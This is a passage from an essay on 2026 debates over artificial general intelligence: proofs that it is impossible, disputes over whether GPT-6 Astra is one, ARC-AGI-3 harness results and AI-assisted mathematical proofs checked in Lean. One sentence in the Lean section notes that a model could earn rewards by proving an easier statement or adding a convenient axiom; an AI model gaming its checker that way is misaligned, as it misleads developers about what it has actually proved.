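Here $n$ is the number of bits needed to describe a situation, and $\epsilon(n)$ is the required margin over chance. The margin can be as small as $1/n^2$, for example, which is one in ten thousand when $n$ is 100. Dr. Ingenia's method may fail most of the time, as long as its chance of finding such a program is not negligible.

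The proof works by contradiction, using a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples of inputs with yes-or-no outputs and must decide whether a short, efficient program predicts every output or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable in general, assuming a standard conjecture in computer science.

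Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could feed it the examples from the puzzle and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, that would show that a good predictor exists, while repeated failures would mean there probably isn't one. Her method would therefore quickly solve a puzzle that has no fast solution, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists.

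They conclude from this that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, or even to have one coherent part of its abilities, such as language or reasoning. They call systems that seem human-like "decoys" and say that tests that fail to expose them are not rigorous enough. Van Rooij and Guest repeated this criticism in 2026 in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*.

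### The gap in the proof

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts that the Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle is hard but denies that this shows human behaviour is hard to learn. The puzzle can involve any pattern that a computer can generate examples of quickly, including patterns designed to be impossible to learn. Dr. Ingenia would need a method that works on all of these patterns to solve the puzzle, but she needs only one that works on human behaviour to build a human-like AI. Human behaviour is highly structured. For instance, chess players follow the rules of chess, and people rarely utter random strings of letters.

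To show that the proof must be flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in it with "labelling the pictures in ImageNet", a collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no machine can feasibly learn to label them, but neural networks have done so since 2012. A similar substitution would "prove" that a machine can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

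The proof does establish that no fast method can learn every pattern that looks learnable, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Learning methods succeed in practice because they have inductive biases, built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design that suits natural images. The theorem can't settle whether some design suits human thought equally well, because that depends on facts about people and the world they live in, which the theorem doesn't include.

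Someone might try to repair the proof by finding some human behaviour that is unlearnable. People can encrypt messages with pen and paper, for example, and a good cipher looks random to anyone without the key. Guerzhoy replies that a failure to learn this would be uninteresting, because the task might become easy if the training data included the key and the working, and without them no person could predict the result either. He does not claim to have proved that human-like intelligence is learnable, so the question remains open.

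The generous conditions in the proof also make it harder to apply to real people. Because the required margin over chance is so small, the theorem would imply, if it applied to them, that no feasible system can do even slightly better than guessing once situations become complicated. Yet a language model given a long question usually produces something a person might say, which a random string of characters almost never is. This doesn't refute the theorem, which is about how difficulty grows with length and not about any particular length, but it is good evidence that human behaviour is not one of the worst-case patterns.

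Even a repaired proof would apply more to imitating people than to ability. Dr. Ingenia has to reproduce what people do, whereas most definitions of AGI are about whether a system can complete tasks. A system trained by reinforcement learning can find methods that no person uses, so it might be a poor model of the human mind and still do legal work better than a lawyer.

### Arguments about any machine

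Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, go further and argue that AGI is mathematically impossible for any computer. A computer can run only models that someone or something has constructed, and they think no adequate model of a human being in a changing environment can ever be constructed. Their main reason is that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, meaning that averages over many cases can't be used to predict what will happen in one case over time.

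They illustrate the idea with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round, so after 100 rounds it is about 130 times the starting amount. But a typical player wins 50 rounds and loses 50, which leaves about half a percent of the original stake. A few enormous winners account for the average, so someone who studied only the average would badly misjudge what happens to almost every player.

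Machine learning has a related weakness. A low error rate in training predicts a low error rate in use only if the new cases come from the same source as the old ones, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that in human life they never do. This means success isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that success is impossible. People also learn from a limited past, and they manage well enough in a changing world without a complete model of it. Landgrebe and Smith don't show why a machine would need one.

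They reply to the evidence from benchmarks by citing OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. The audit found that several models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, which inflates their scores. It also examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions, which make models look worse than they are. The audit is a good reason to distrust the exact scores, but it doesn't support a particular conclusion about what models can't do.

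Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, takes a less absolute position. He lists 23 constraints on general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and argues that progress on one does not carry over to the others. If so, neither a single new design nor larger models alone could produce AGI. One constraint is that symbols must connect to something beyond other symbols, as in the octopus example. Bakshi examines only six of the constraints in depth and accepts that designs already in development may resolve some of them. His legal examples also mix ability with legal status. A system may be unable to sign a contract because the law doesn't recognise it, however well it understands the terms.

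Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "general" is too imprecise for general intelligence to be called possible or impossible until someone specifies the set of tasks, how often each occurs, how to measure success and what resources the system may use. Without such limits, people would fail any test of generality, since no one can solve every problem. The ten-ability test is one way of specifying these details, and its equal weights are a choice about which tasks matter.

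Majumdar also proves that a system can stop qualifying as an AGI after a tiny change in the mix of tasks. Suppose AGI requires success on 95% of tasks and a system achieves exactly that. If one task in a hundred, which the system always completes, is replaced by one it always fails, its success rate falls to 94% and it no longer qualifies, although it is almost as useful as before.

His last result does apply to every machine. No computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether that system is an AGI, and this includes a system judging itself. Majumdar concludes that recursive self-improvement is ill-defined if it depends on a system certifying its own generality. The process described in *AI 2027* doesn't depend on this. A company only has to test whether each new model does better research than the last, and it can act on the results even if the tests are sometimes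 wrong.

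## The dispute over whether AGI arrived in 2026

No program can certify generality for every possible system, but people still have to judge existing ones. In 2026, they argued about whether any of these was already an AGI. A commentary in *Nature* started the argument in February, and OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra restarted it in September.

### Judging machines as people judge each other

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. They start from the common informal definition that a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the mental tasks a person can. They then describe general intelligence as enough breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and enough depth, meaning doing well in those areas. They admit that any exact threshold is arbitrary and rely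 on clear examples. People have general intelligence, but a pocket calculator doesn't, even though it is superhuman at arithmetic.

Chen and colleagues mainly argue that it is only fair to judge machines the way people judge each other. People infer whether a colleague understands her work from what she says and which problems she solves, without looking inside her head.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson of the University of California San Diego summarises. The lowest, Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, but they don't demand this for AGI because few people achieve it. They say leading models have met the other two.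 In one Turing test, for example, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they correctly identified the real people as human.

Chen and colleagues also reject several supposed requirements for general intelligence. They argue that a system doesn't need to set its own goals, because an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent. They also think it doesn't matter that models need far more data than children do, because a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year.

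The chess example works only if general intelligence means having skills. If it means acquiring them, the quick learner is more intelligent, and an employer who moved both masters to a new game would soon see that one learn it faster.

Philosophers raised other objections. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by comparison with people, but then call requiring bodily abilities a human-centred bias. It is reasonable to exclude physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do, but the exclusion belongs in the definition. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the commentary by Chen and colleagues slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters for forecasting. An ordinary adult has general intelligence but couldn't start most jobs tomorrow, so a machine could meet the commentary's standard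 and still fall far short of the one in OpenAI's charter.

### The same answers from a different process

Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied in *Nature* that Chen and colleagues confuse a statistical approximation of intelligence with intelligence itself, which is a newer form of the "stochastic parrots" argument. They say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations and that high scores on known tests don't show that a model has it. Developers can train a model on a benchmark or on close copies of it, and the model may then do worse on real cases that differ only slightly from the benchmark.

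They also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among pictures they had never seen. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly. In a more recent study, language models often gave news outlets the same reliability ratings as human evaluators. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models still tended to give confident ratings.

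The news study is good evidence that agreement on ordinary cases can hide a serious weakness. It is weaker evidence against judging systems by behaviour, because the researchers found the weakness by observing behaviour. A test with more doubtful cases, and credit for admitting doubt, would have exposed it. Behavioural tests would also expose the pigeons' limits, because the pigeons would fail almost any other task. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also appeal to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, but that definition counts only the rewards an agent collects, not how it chooses its actions.

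Knowing the process is still useful, because it can suggest where a system will fail before anyone tests it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a stronger argument when they ask for evidence from unfamiliar situations. Their other evidence, AI's modest economic effects so far, could equally reflect slow adoption.

### Systems built to seem intelligent

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) blames the *Nature* commentary's conclusion on functionalism, which he describes as the assumption that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. Philosophers usually use the term more strictly, for the view that a mental state is defined by its role in relation to inputs, other internal states and behaviour. A functionalist in that sense would care about a system's internal organisation as well as its answers.

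Salvaggio's main objection is that the test is circular. Engineers optimise language models to produce text that resembles the work of a thoughtful person, so the resemblance can't be evidence of thought.

This is a strong objection to the Turing test, where judges can assess little except resemblance. It is much weaker when success depends on something other than appearance. A flying school trains students for the flying test, but passing still shows that they can fly, because they have to land the plane. Salvaggio accepts this for programming, since code either runs or doesn't. He doubts that it holds for tasks such as consoling a lonely person, who may feel better after talking to a chatbot while becoming more isolated. His objection therefore applies mainly to open-ended tasks, where scores were already least reliable.

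The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a more general objection on Daily Nous. He imagines a huge look-up table that lists a suitable reply to everything anyone might type. It would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concludes that people judging whether a system is intelligent should use everything they know about it, including who built it and why, just as a shopper who knows that a store sells convincing wax fruit should check that its apples are real.

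No real model could be such a table, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{400}$ possible strings of 100 words. A model has to work out its replies in some way. Maudlin grants that the table is physically impossible and says that his point is conceptual. He is right that correct behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence, but a table that really had an answer for everything would be as useful to an employer as a mind. For forecasting, the important question is whether a system still behaves correctly on tasks that nobody prepared it for.

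### "AGI has arrived"

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age. Days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Fortune (2026) reports that Huang also mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips used for training, and that Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI.

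One problem with the claim that AGI arrived in 2026 is that it doesn't define AGI. Earlier in the year, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, by which he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. R&D World reported that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. By that standard, AGI could have arrived before Astra and still been unable to replace most of Nvidia's staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", while also suggesting that it was "sort of" here.

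AGI Society responded by comparing Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It could list evidence only from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a system must create something its designers can't explain. Other tests include the Employment Test, which concerns paid jobs, and the Coffee Test, in which a robot makes coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. AGI Society also warned against crediting Astra with the achievements of other systems. For example, a stronger internal model produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, and Astra helped formalise and verify it.

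OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 72.6% on a test of computer use and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. These results don't show that Astra could already do almost any intellectual task on a computer, which Brockman had predicted AGI would be able to do. OpenAI gives no human scores for comparison, so it is also unclear whether people would do better.

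An index that combines many tests also showed little sign of a general leap. The technology news site TNW reports, in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, that Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the same as the model it replaced. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the score had risen from 7.8% to 62.7% under the same harness.

### A game without instructions

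ARC-AGI-3 was the most important evidence for the claims about Astra because it tests how well a system learns something new. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, holds this position, which directly opposes the argument about the two chess masters.

The benchmark consists of 135 small games, most of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to try things, notice what changes, work out the goal and then plan how to reach it. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps very little. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

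The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the system completes it in $a$, its score is

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a limit on the credit for beating the baseline. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a system that matched the baseline on three and then got stuck would score 40%.

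ARC-AGI-3's designers kept a game if at least two of ten members of the public completed it, so "humans can solve 100%" doesn't mean that a typical person can solve every game. The human baseline for each level also comes only from people who completed that level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

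When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, the best model scored 0.5%. About six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for Astra with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. A system that completed every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline would also score 62.7%, so that figure is not the share of games Astra won.

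In a run with preserved reasoning, Astra took fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could solve the games, but says this was wrong for Astra. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with the same type of harness by December.

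### Was the missing 37% a structural limit?

ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings for how much it reasons before acting. The choice of harness mattered more than any of them.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

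With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI had complained about this type of set-up in July. The harness discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after each move, so the model had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

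Whether this is legitimate depends on what the harness adds. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses built to solve the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that researchers at Duke University wrote after studying a few of the games. It raised Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The Duke harness supplied a strategy that worked only in some games, whereas OpenAI's supplied memory, which helps in all of them.

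Astra had the same weights under both harnesses, so an inability to work out unfamiliar rules can't explain the 37-point gap. Human testers also kept their memories between moves, so the harness that preserves reasoning more closely matches how ARC Prize tested people. A person who forgot everything after each move and had to rely on notes would also do badly, and nobody would conclude that they couldn't reason.

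ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. This requirement is reasonable, because deciding what to write down is a useful skill. But it gives forecasters little reason to expect a lasting limit. The software that removed the problem is general, and the run that scored 99.9% cost less than the one that scored 62.7%.

The harness preserved what Astra had worked out within a game but left the weights unchanged, so the result is not evidence of continual learning.

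A near-perfect score also doesn't set Astra apart from older models. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it, compared with about 30% without. If such a score were enough to make a system an AGI, Opus 5 with that harness would be one too.

### What a full score does not prove

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that a full score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this for Astra, saying "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Unlike much real work, the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Counting actions also leaves out the cost of training and computing. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses.

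It is also hard to know how unfamiliar the games were to Astra. The private games were not available for training, but a developer can generate huge numbers of similar puzzles. ARC Prize suspects something like this happened with its earlier benchmarks, because Google's Gemini 3 used their colour codes correctly without being told them. OpenAI says its harness settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but the training data could still have included similar puzzles.

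Even so, the result poses a problem for Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who wanted evidence of flexible behaviour in new situations. ARC-AGI-3 comes much closer to providing it than a bar exam does, though it covers only one kind of new situation. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he strongly expected Astra to fail at something trivial that an eight-year-old can do. The results of *Humanity's First Exam* later gave his prediction some support.

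Marcus answered Huang with a broader test he had devised with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. They chose ten different tasks and agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. The tasks include learning the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, writing a Pulitzer-calibre book or an Oscar-calibre screenplay, and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several look more like tests of superintelligence, and accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts.

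The objection is correct that the test is difficult, since hardly anyone could do even one of the three prize-level tasks. But Marcus and Brundage offered success as evidence that a system is general, and failing doesn't show that a system isn't general. A system that completed only the other seven tasks would fail their test, but it might be able to do most of the work in an accounting firm.

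## Mathematical proofs by AI in 2025 and 2026

People have solved every game in ARC-AGI-3 but no open problem in mathematics, so a model that solves an open problem cannot be repeating an answer from its training data. Between July 2025 and November 2026, AI systems went from school competition problems to the most famous open problem in mathematics. Forecasters have difficulty working out how much this implies about other mental work.

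### From competition problems to fluid flow

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They scored 35 out of 42 points, a gold-medal score. AI's progress on unsolved problems has since "compounded rapidly," according to a description quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*.

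The people who set Olympiad problems know that a fairly short solution exists, but mathematicians working on research problems have no such assurance. In December 2025, the mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open research problem without human help. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, the model used techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry instead of the usual methods.

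In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Fable to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about when certain functions can be reversed. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was not very impressed, pointing out that one counterexample is enough to disprove a conjecture and that machines can check far more candidates than people can. A proof has to cover every case, usually infinitely many, so checking examples is not enough.

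OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations in September was harder to dismiss. The equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that a quantity such as speed becomes infinite at some point within a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can if a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem. A hundred of them first solved a simpler version, which ignores friction inside the fluid, in roughly 50 hours, and OpenAI then concentrated on the full problem. The proof took 88 hours in all, so the agents did up to 880,000 hours, or about a century, of work.

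The agents also benefited from what people already knew. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had pioneered the approach of forcing a blow-up, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent almost a year extending it with AI models. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it began its effort after hearing rumours that two famous problems had been solved. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw Alpöge and Buckmaster's unpublished work, but could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The rumour itself also helped, because it suggested that an effort that would have cost a customer about $15 million might succeed.

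### How Lean checks a proof

OpenAI could announce the result with confidence because GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Lean treats a mathematical statement as a specification and a proof as a program that meets it. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that the program uses only permitted rules and axioms.

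Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean defines an even number as some whole number added to itself, so the two numbers can be written as $k+k$ and $m+m$. The proof must include a number that gives their sum when added to itself. Lean accepts $k+m$ after confirming that $(k+m)+(k+m)$ equals the sum, but it rejects a proof that uses $k\times m$, however persuasive the accompanying explanation is.

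This makes Lean unusually well suited to reinforcement learning, which needs a scoring program that rarely makes mistakes. Lean doesn't need an answer key, so developers can train a model on statements that nobody has proved. It also identifies the step that failed, which lets the model repair an attempt instead of starting again. Google DeepMind used Lean this way to train the main part of the system that earned a silver-medal score at the 2024 Olympiad. *Nature* published the paper about the system in November 2025, according to the timeline on the Lean website.

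Lean cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended. A model could earn rewards by proving an easier statement or by adding a convenient axiom, so developers have to set the statement in advance and check which assumptions the proof uses.

The same checks mattered when Alpöge announced on November 20 that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

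$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\cdots$$

and extends to complex numbers for which the sum itself has no finite value. Apart from the zeros at $-2, -4, -6$ and so on, every number $s$ with $\zeta(s)=0$ has a real part of exactly one half. This limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. The standard estimate of how many primes there are below a million is 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error in such estimates grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number.

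Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, so anyone checking the proof could use an existing definition. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's definition and used only Lean's three standard axioms. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. They had run it through several independently written checkers, two of which are formally proven not to accept an incorrect argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

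### Who did what in the Riemann proof

Alpöge described the collaboration in a four-page letter. He had planned since his student days to attempt the problem decades later, and had tried to learn every tool that might help, according to Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026). In October and November 2026, he steered the work toward combining two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting. He then found the corresponding situation in the real problem, after which, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

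The letter gives one example of Claude's contribution. The argument descends from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement about a simpler system that resembles the whole numbers. Stepanov's method limits how many solutions an equation can have. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros, counting repeats. If someone can build a polynomial with a zero repeated at least $m$ times at each of $N$ solutions, then

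$$N\le \frac{D}{m}$$

For example, a polynomial of degree 1,000 whose zeros are each repeated ten times can have at most 100 distinct solutions. Mathematicians confirm the repeats by differentiating the polynomial, but they can't differentiate whole numbers.

Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeats with a chain of theta lifts, which transform one kind of highly symmetric function into another. In a letter quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge credits both of them with the idea of a chain and Claude with its length. For a weighted count of the primes up to $X$, Claude suggested $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, which is a thousand when $X$ is a million. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs" and wrote that there had been tens of such moments.

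Claude's part included mathematics that Alpöge had not mastered, especially higher-rank automorphic forms. He relied on a machine-written summary to describe it and warned that his description "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He could still be confident in the proof because Lean had checked it.

The letter is the main evidence about the division of labour, and its author works for the company that makes Claude. Outsiders cannot tell how Claude would have done with a less knowledgeable guide. But the letter also gives Alpöge a large role. Steven Strogatz, a Cornell mathematician quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse".

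OpenAI may have contributed too. On October 6, it announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker claim that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Mowshowitz says that Alpöge's timeline runs from an OpenAI announcement that day to November 16.

### One prompt and four thousand problems

Other results from the same months involved much less guidance. In August, Claude improved a long-standing result related to the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic, the person supervising it mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Claude's subagents reviewed the proofs, looked for counterexamples and re-proved the result from scratch.

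OpenAI's October 6 release was the largest test of a model working with little guidance. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, October 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). Mowshowitz (October 2026) says in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The manuscripts contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the problems.

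| Result | What people supplied | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Zeta function, August | The task and encouragement | Found, reviewed and re-proved the result |
| Navier–Stokes, September | The problem, earlier research and money for about 10,000 agents | Found the proof and translated it into Lean |
| October batch | Mostly one prompt per problem | Got results on 372 problems |
| Riemann, November | The general approach and guidance along the way | Worked out many of the key steps |

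The success rate for the October batch is

$$\frac{372}{4000}\approx 9\%$$

A mathematician who got results on 9% of a long list of open problems would be extraordinary, even though the same rate would be unacceptable in routine work such as accounting. The 9% includes partial progress, so the share of problems fully solved may be lower. But most problems got only one prompt, and further attempts or expert guidance might have solved more.

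A percentage like this means little without the list of problems. In 2024, a Meta model solved 10.1% of a set of problems about whether changing systems stay stable, but Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* says those problems were randomly generated. OpenAI's rate is almost the same but far more impressive because it was achieved on open problems.

The rate is most useful for judging what a model can do without much help. Someone who gives it one particular open problem of the same kind should expect a 9% chance of a result. With ten such problems, the chance of at least one result is about 62% if the outcomes are independent. The landmark proofs show how far AI can get on a problem chosen for its importance, with expert guidance or enormous computing power, but not how often such efforts succeed. OpenAI's September effort covered the six Millennium Prize problems that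 were still open, from a set of seven famous problems chosen in 2000, each with a $1 million prize. The company announced a solution to one.

### Are the models only recombining text?

These results refute the claim that language models can retrieve mathematics but never do anything original. Lean alone can't account for them, because generating text at random until Lean accepted it would almost never produce a proof. If a proof needs 30 steps and each step has ten plausible options, there are $10^{30}$ possible sequences. A model that finds a proof in days must be choosing promising steps most of the time.

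One can still call the result recombination in a looser sense. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Terence Tao, one of the most respected living mathematicians, said before the proof that the Riemann hypothesis would probably require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Connecting old ideas is a kind of recombination, but human mathematicians make discoveries that way too, so calling the result recombination in this sense doesn't imply any limit on what models can do.

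### Replacing a mathematician

The proofs support the substitute view for one part of a mathematician's work, proving a given statement. On the day Alpöge published, the independent mathematician Alessandro Masullo released an unfinished proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. His former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad of Stanford, called it credible and without major gaps. If Masullo's proof is correct, a person could have solved the problem alone, but Alpöge and Claude finished first, after about six weeks of recorded steps.

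Mathematicians also decide which statements are worth proving. People chose all the targets in the table, and the October batch depended on a list of questions mathematicians had asked over decades. Tao worries that AI companies treat such problems mainly as ways to show off their models. He had hoped that AI would serve mathematicians as microscopes serve biologists, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*. He argues that the companies rarely publish failed approaches, which often lead to later discoveries. He also argues that mathematicians may stop sharing unfinished ideas if someone with more computing power can use them first.

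Many mathematicians also value a proof for the theory that comes with it. To prove the statement behind Stepanov's argument in the 1940s, André Weil helped rebuild the foundations of algebraic geometry. Stepanov's later proof was more elementary, but mathematicians still use Weil's theory. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who says that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that Alpöge's release "doesn't answer it at all". Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof without fully understanding it.

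Part of this criticism may not last. Alpöge admits that the code is "full of garbage" and expects a much simpler argument, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. A shorter version, of 76,000 lines, appeared five days after the first, and Michael Rubinstein (November 2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his computer checks confirmed it. AI could also help people understand the proof. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, thinks the proof could rank among the greatest results in the subject once people understand it.

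The need for a skilled guide may not last either, since human partners eventually added nothing to the play of chess programs. None of these results tested whether models can choose problems or build theories well, which is a better reason to doubt full substitution. Testing this would take years, because mathematicians can judge a new definition or conjecture only by what they later do with it.

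### What checking makes possible

The evidence best supports the view that AI can do exceptional work where answers can be checked. Even a 9% success rate is useful when a computer can check the attempts and discard the failures. Without automatic checking, experts would have to read about 4,000 attempts to find the 372 with results.

AI can also succeed where no computer checks the answer. The models at the 2025 Olympiad wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and people graded them. Only about 45% of the October manuscripts came with computer-checkable code (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, November 2026). Skills that models learn from checkable problems evidently carry over to proofs without an automatic check. But mathematical writing is a favourable case, because experts usually agree on whether a proof is correct.

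Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A planner can check whether the hall is free, but not whether the guests will enjoy the evening, and can't try the same wedding a thousand times. Much of an accountant's work is closer to mathematics because software can check that a balance sheet adds up, though it may not be able to tell whether an estimate of unpaid debts is reasonable.

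Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including the work of improving AI. Some of that work has such tests. An engineer can measure within minutes whether new code trains a model faster, but may need months of experiments to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing.

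## AI at work on AI research: benchmarks against company records

AI research combines work that is easy to check with work that takes judgment, so it is a good field for testing whether success at one carries over to the other. METR tests models mainly on fixed, automatically scored tasks, and in 2026 AI companies began publishing records of how agents handle real requests from the companies' own researchers. The two kinds of evidence seem to conflict. By November, the best models could complete test tasks that take a person a working week, but OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the research assignments that would take a person two to four hours.

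### How METR computes a time horizon

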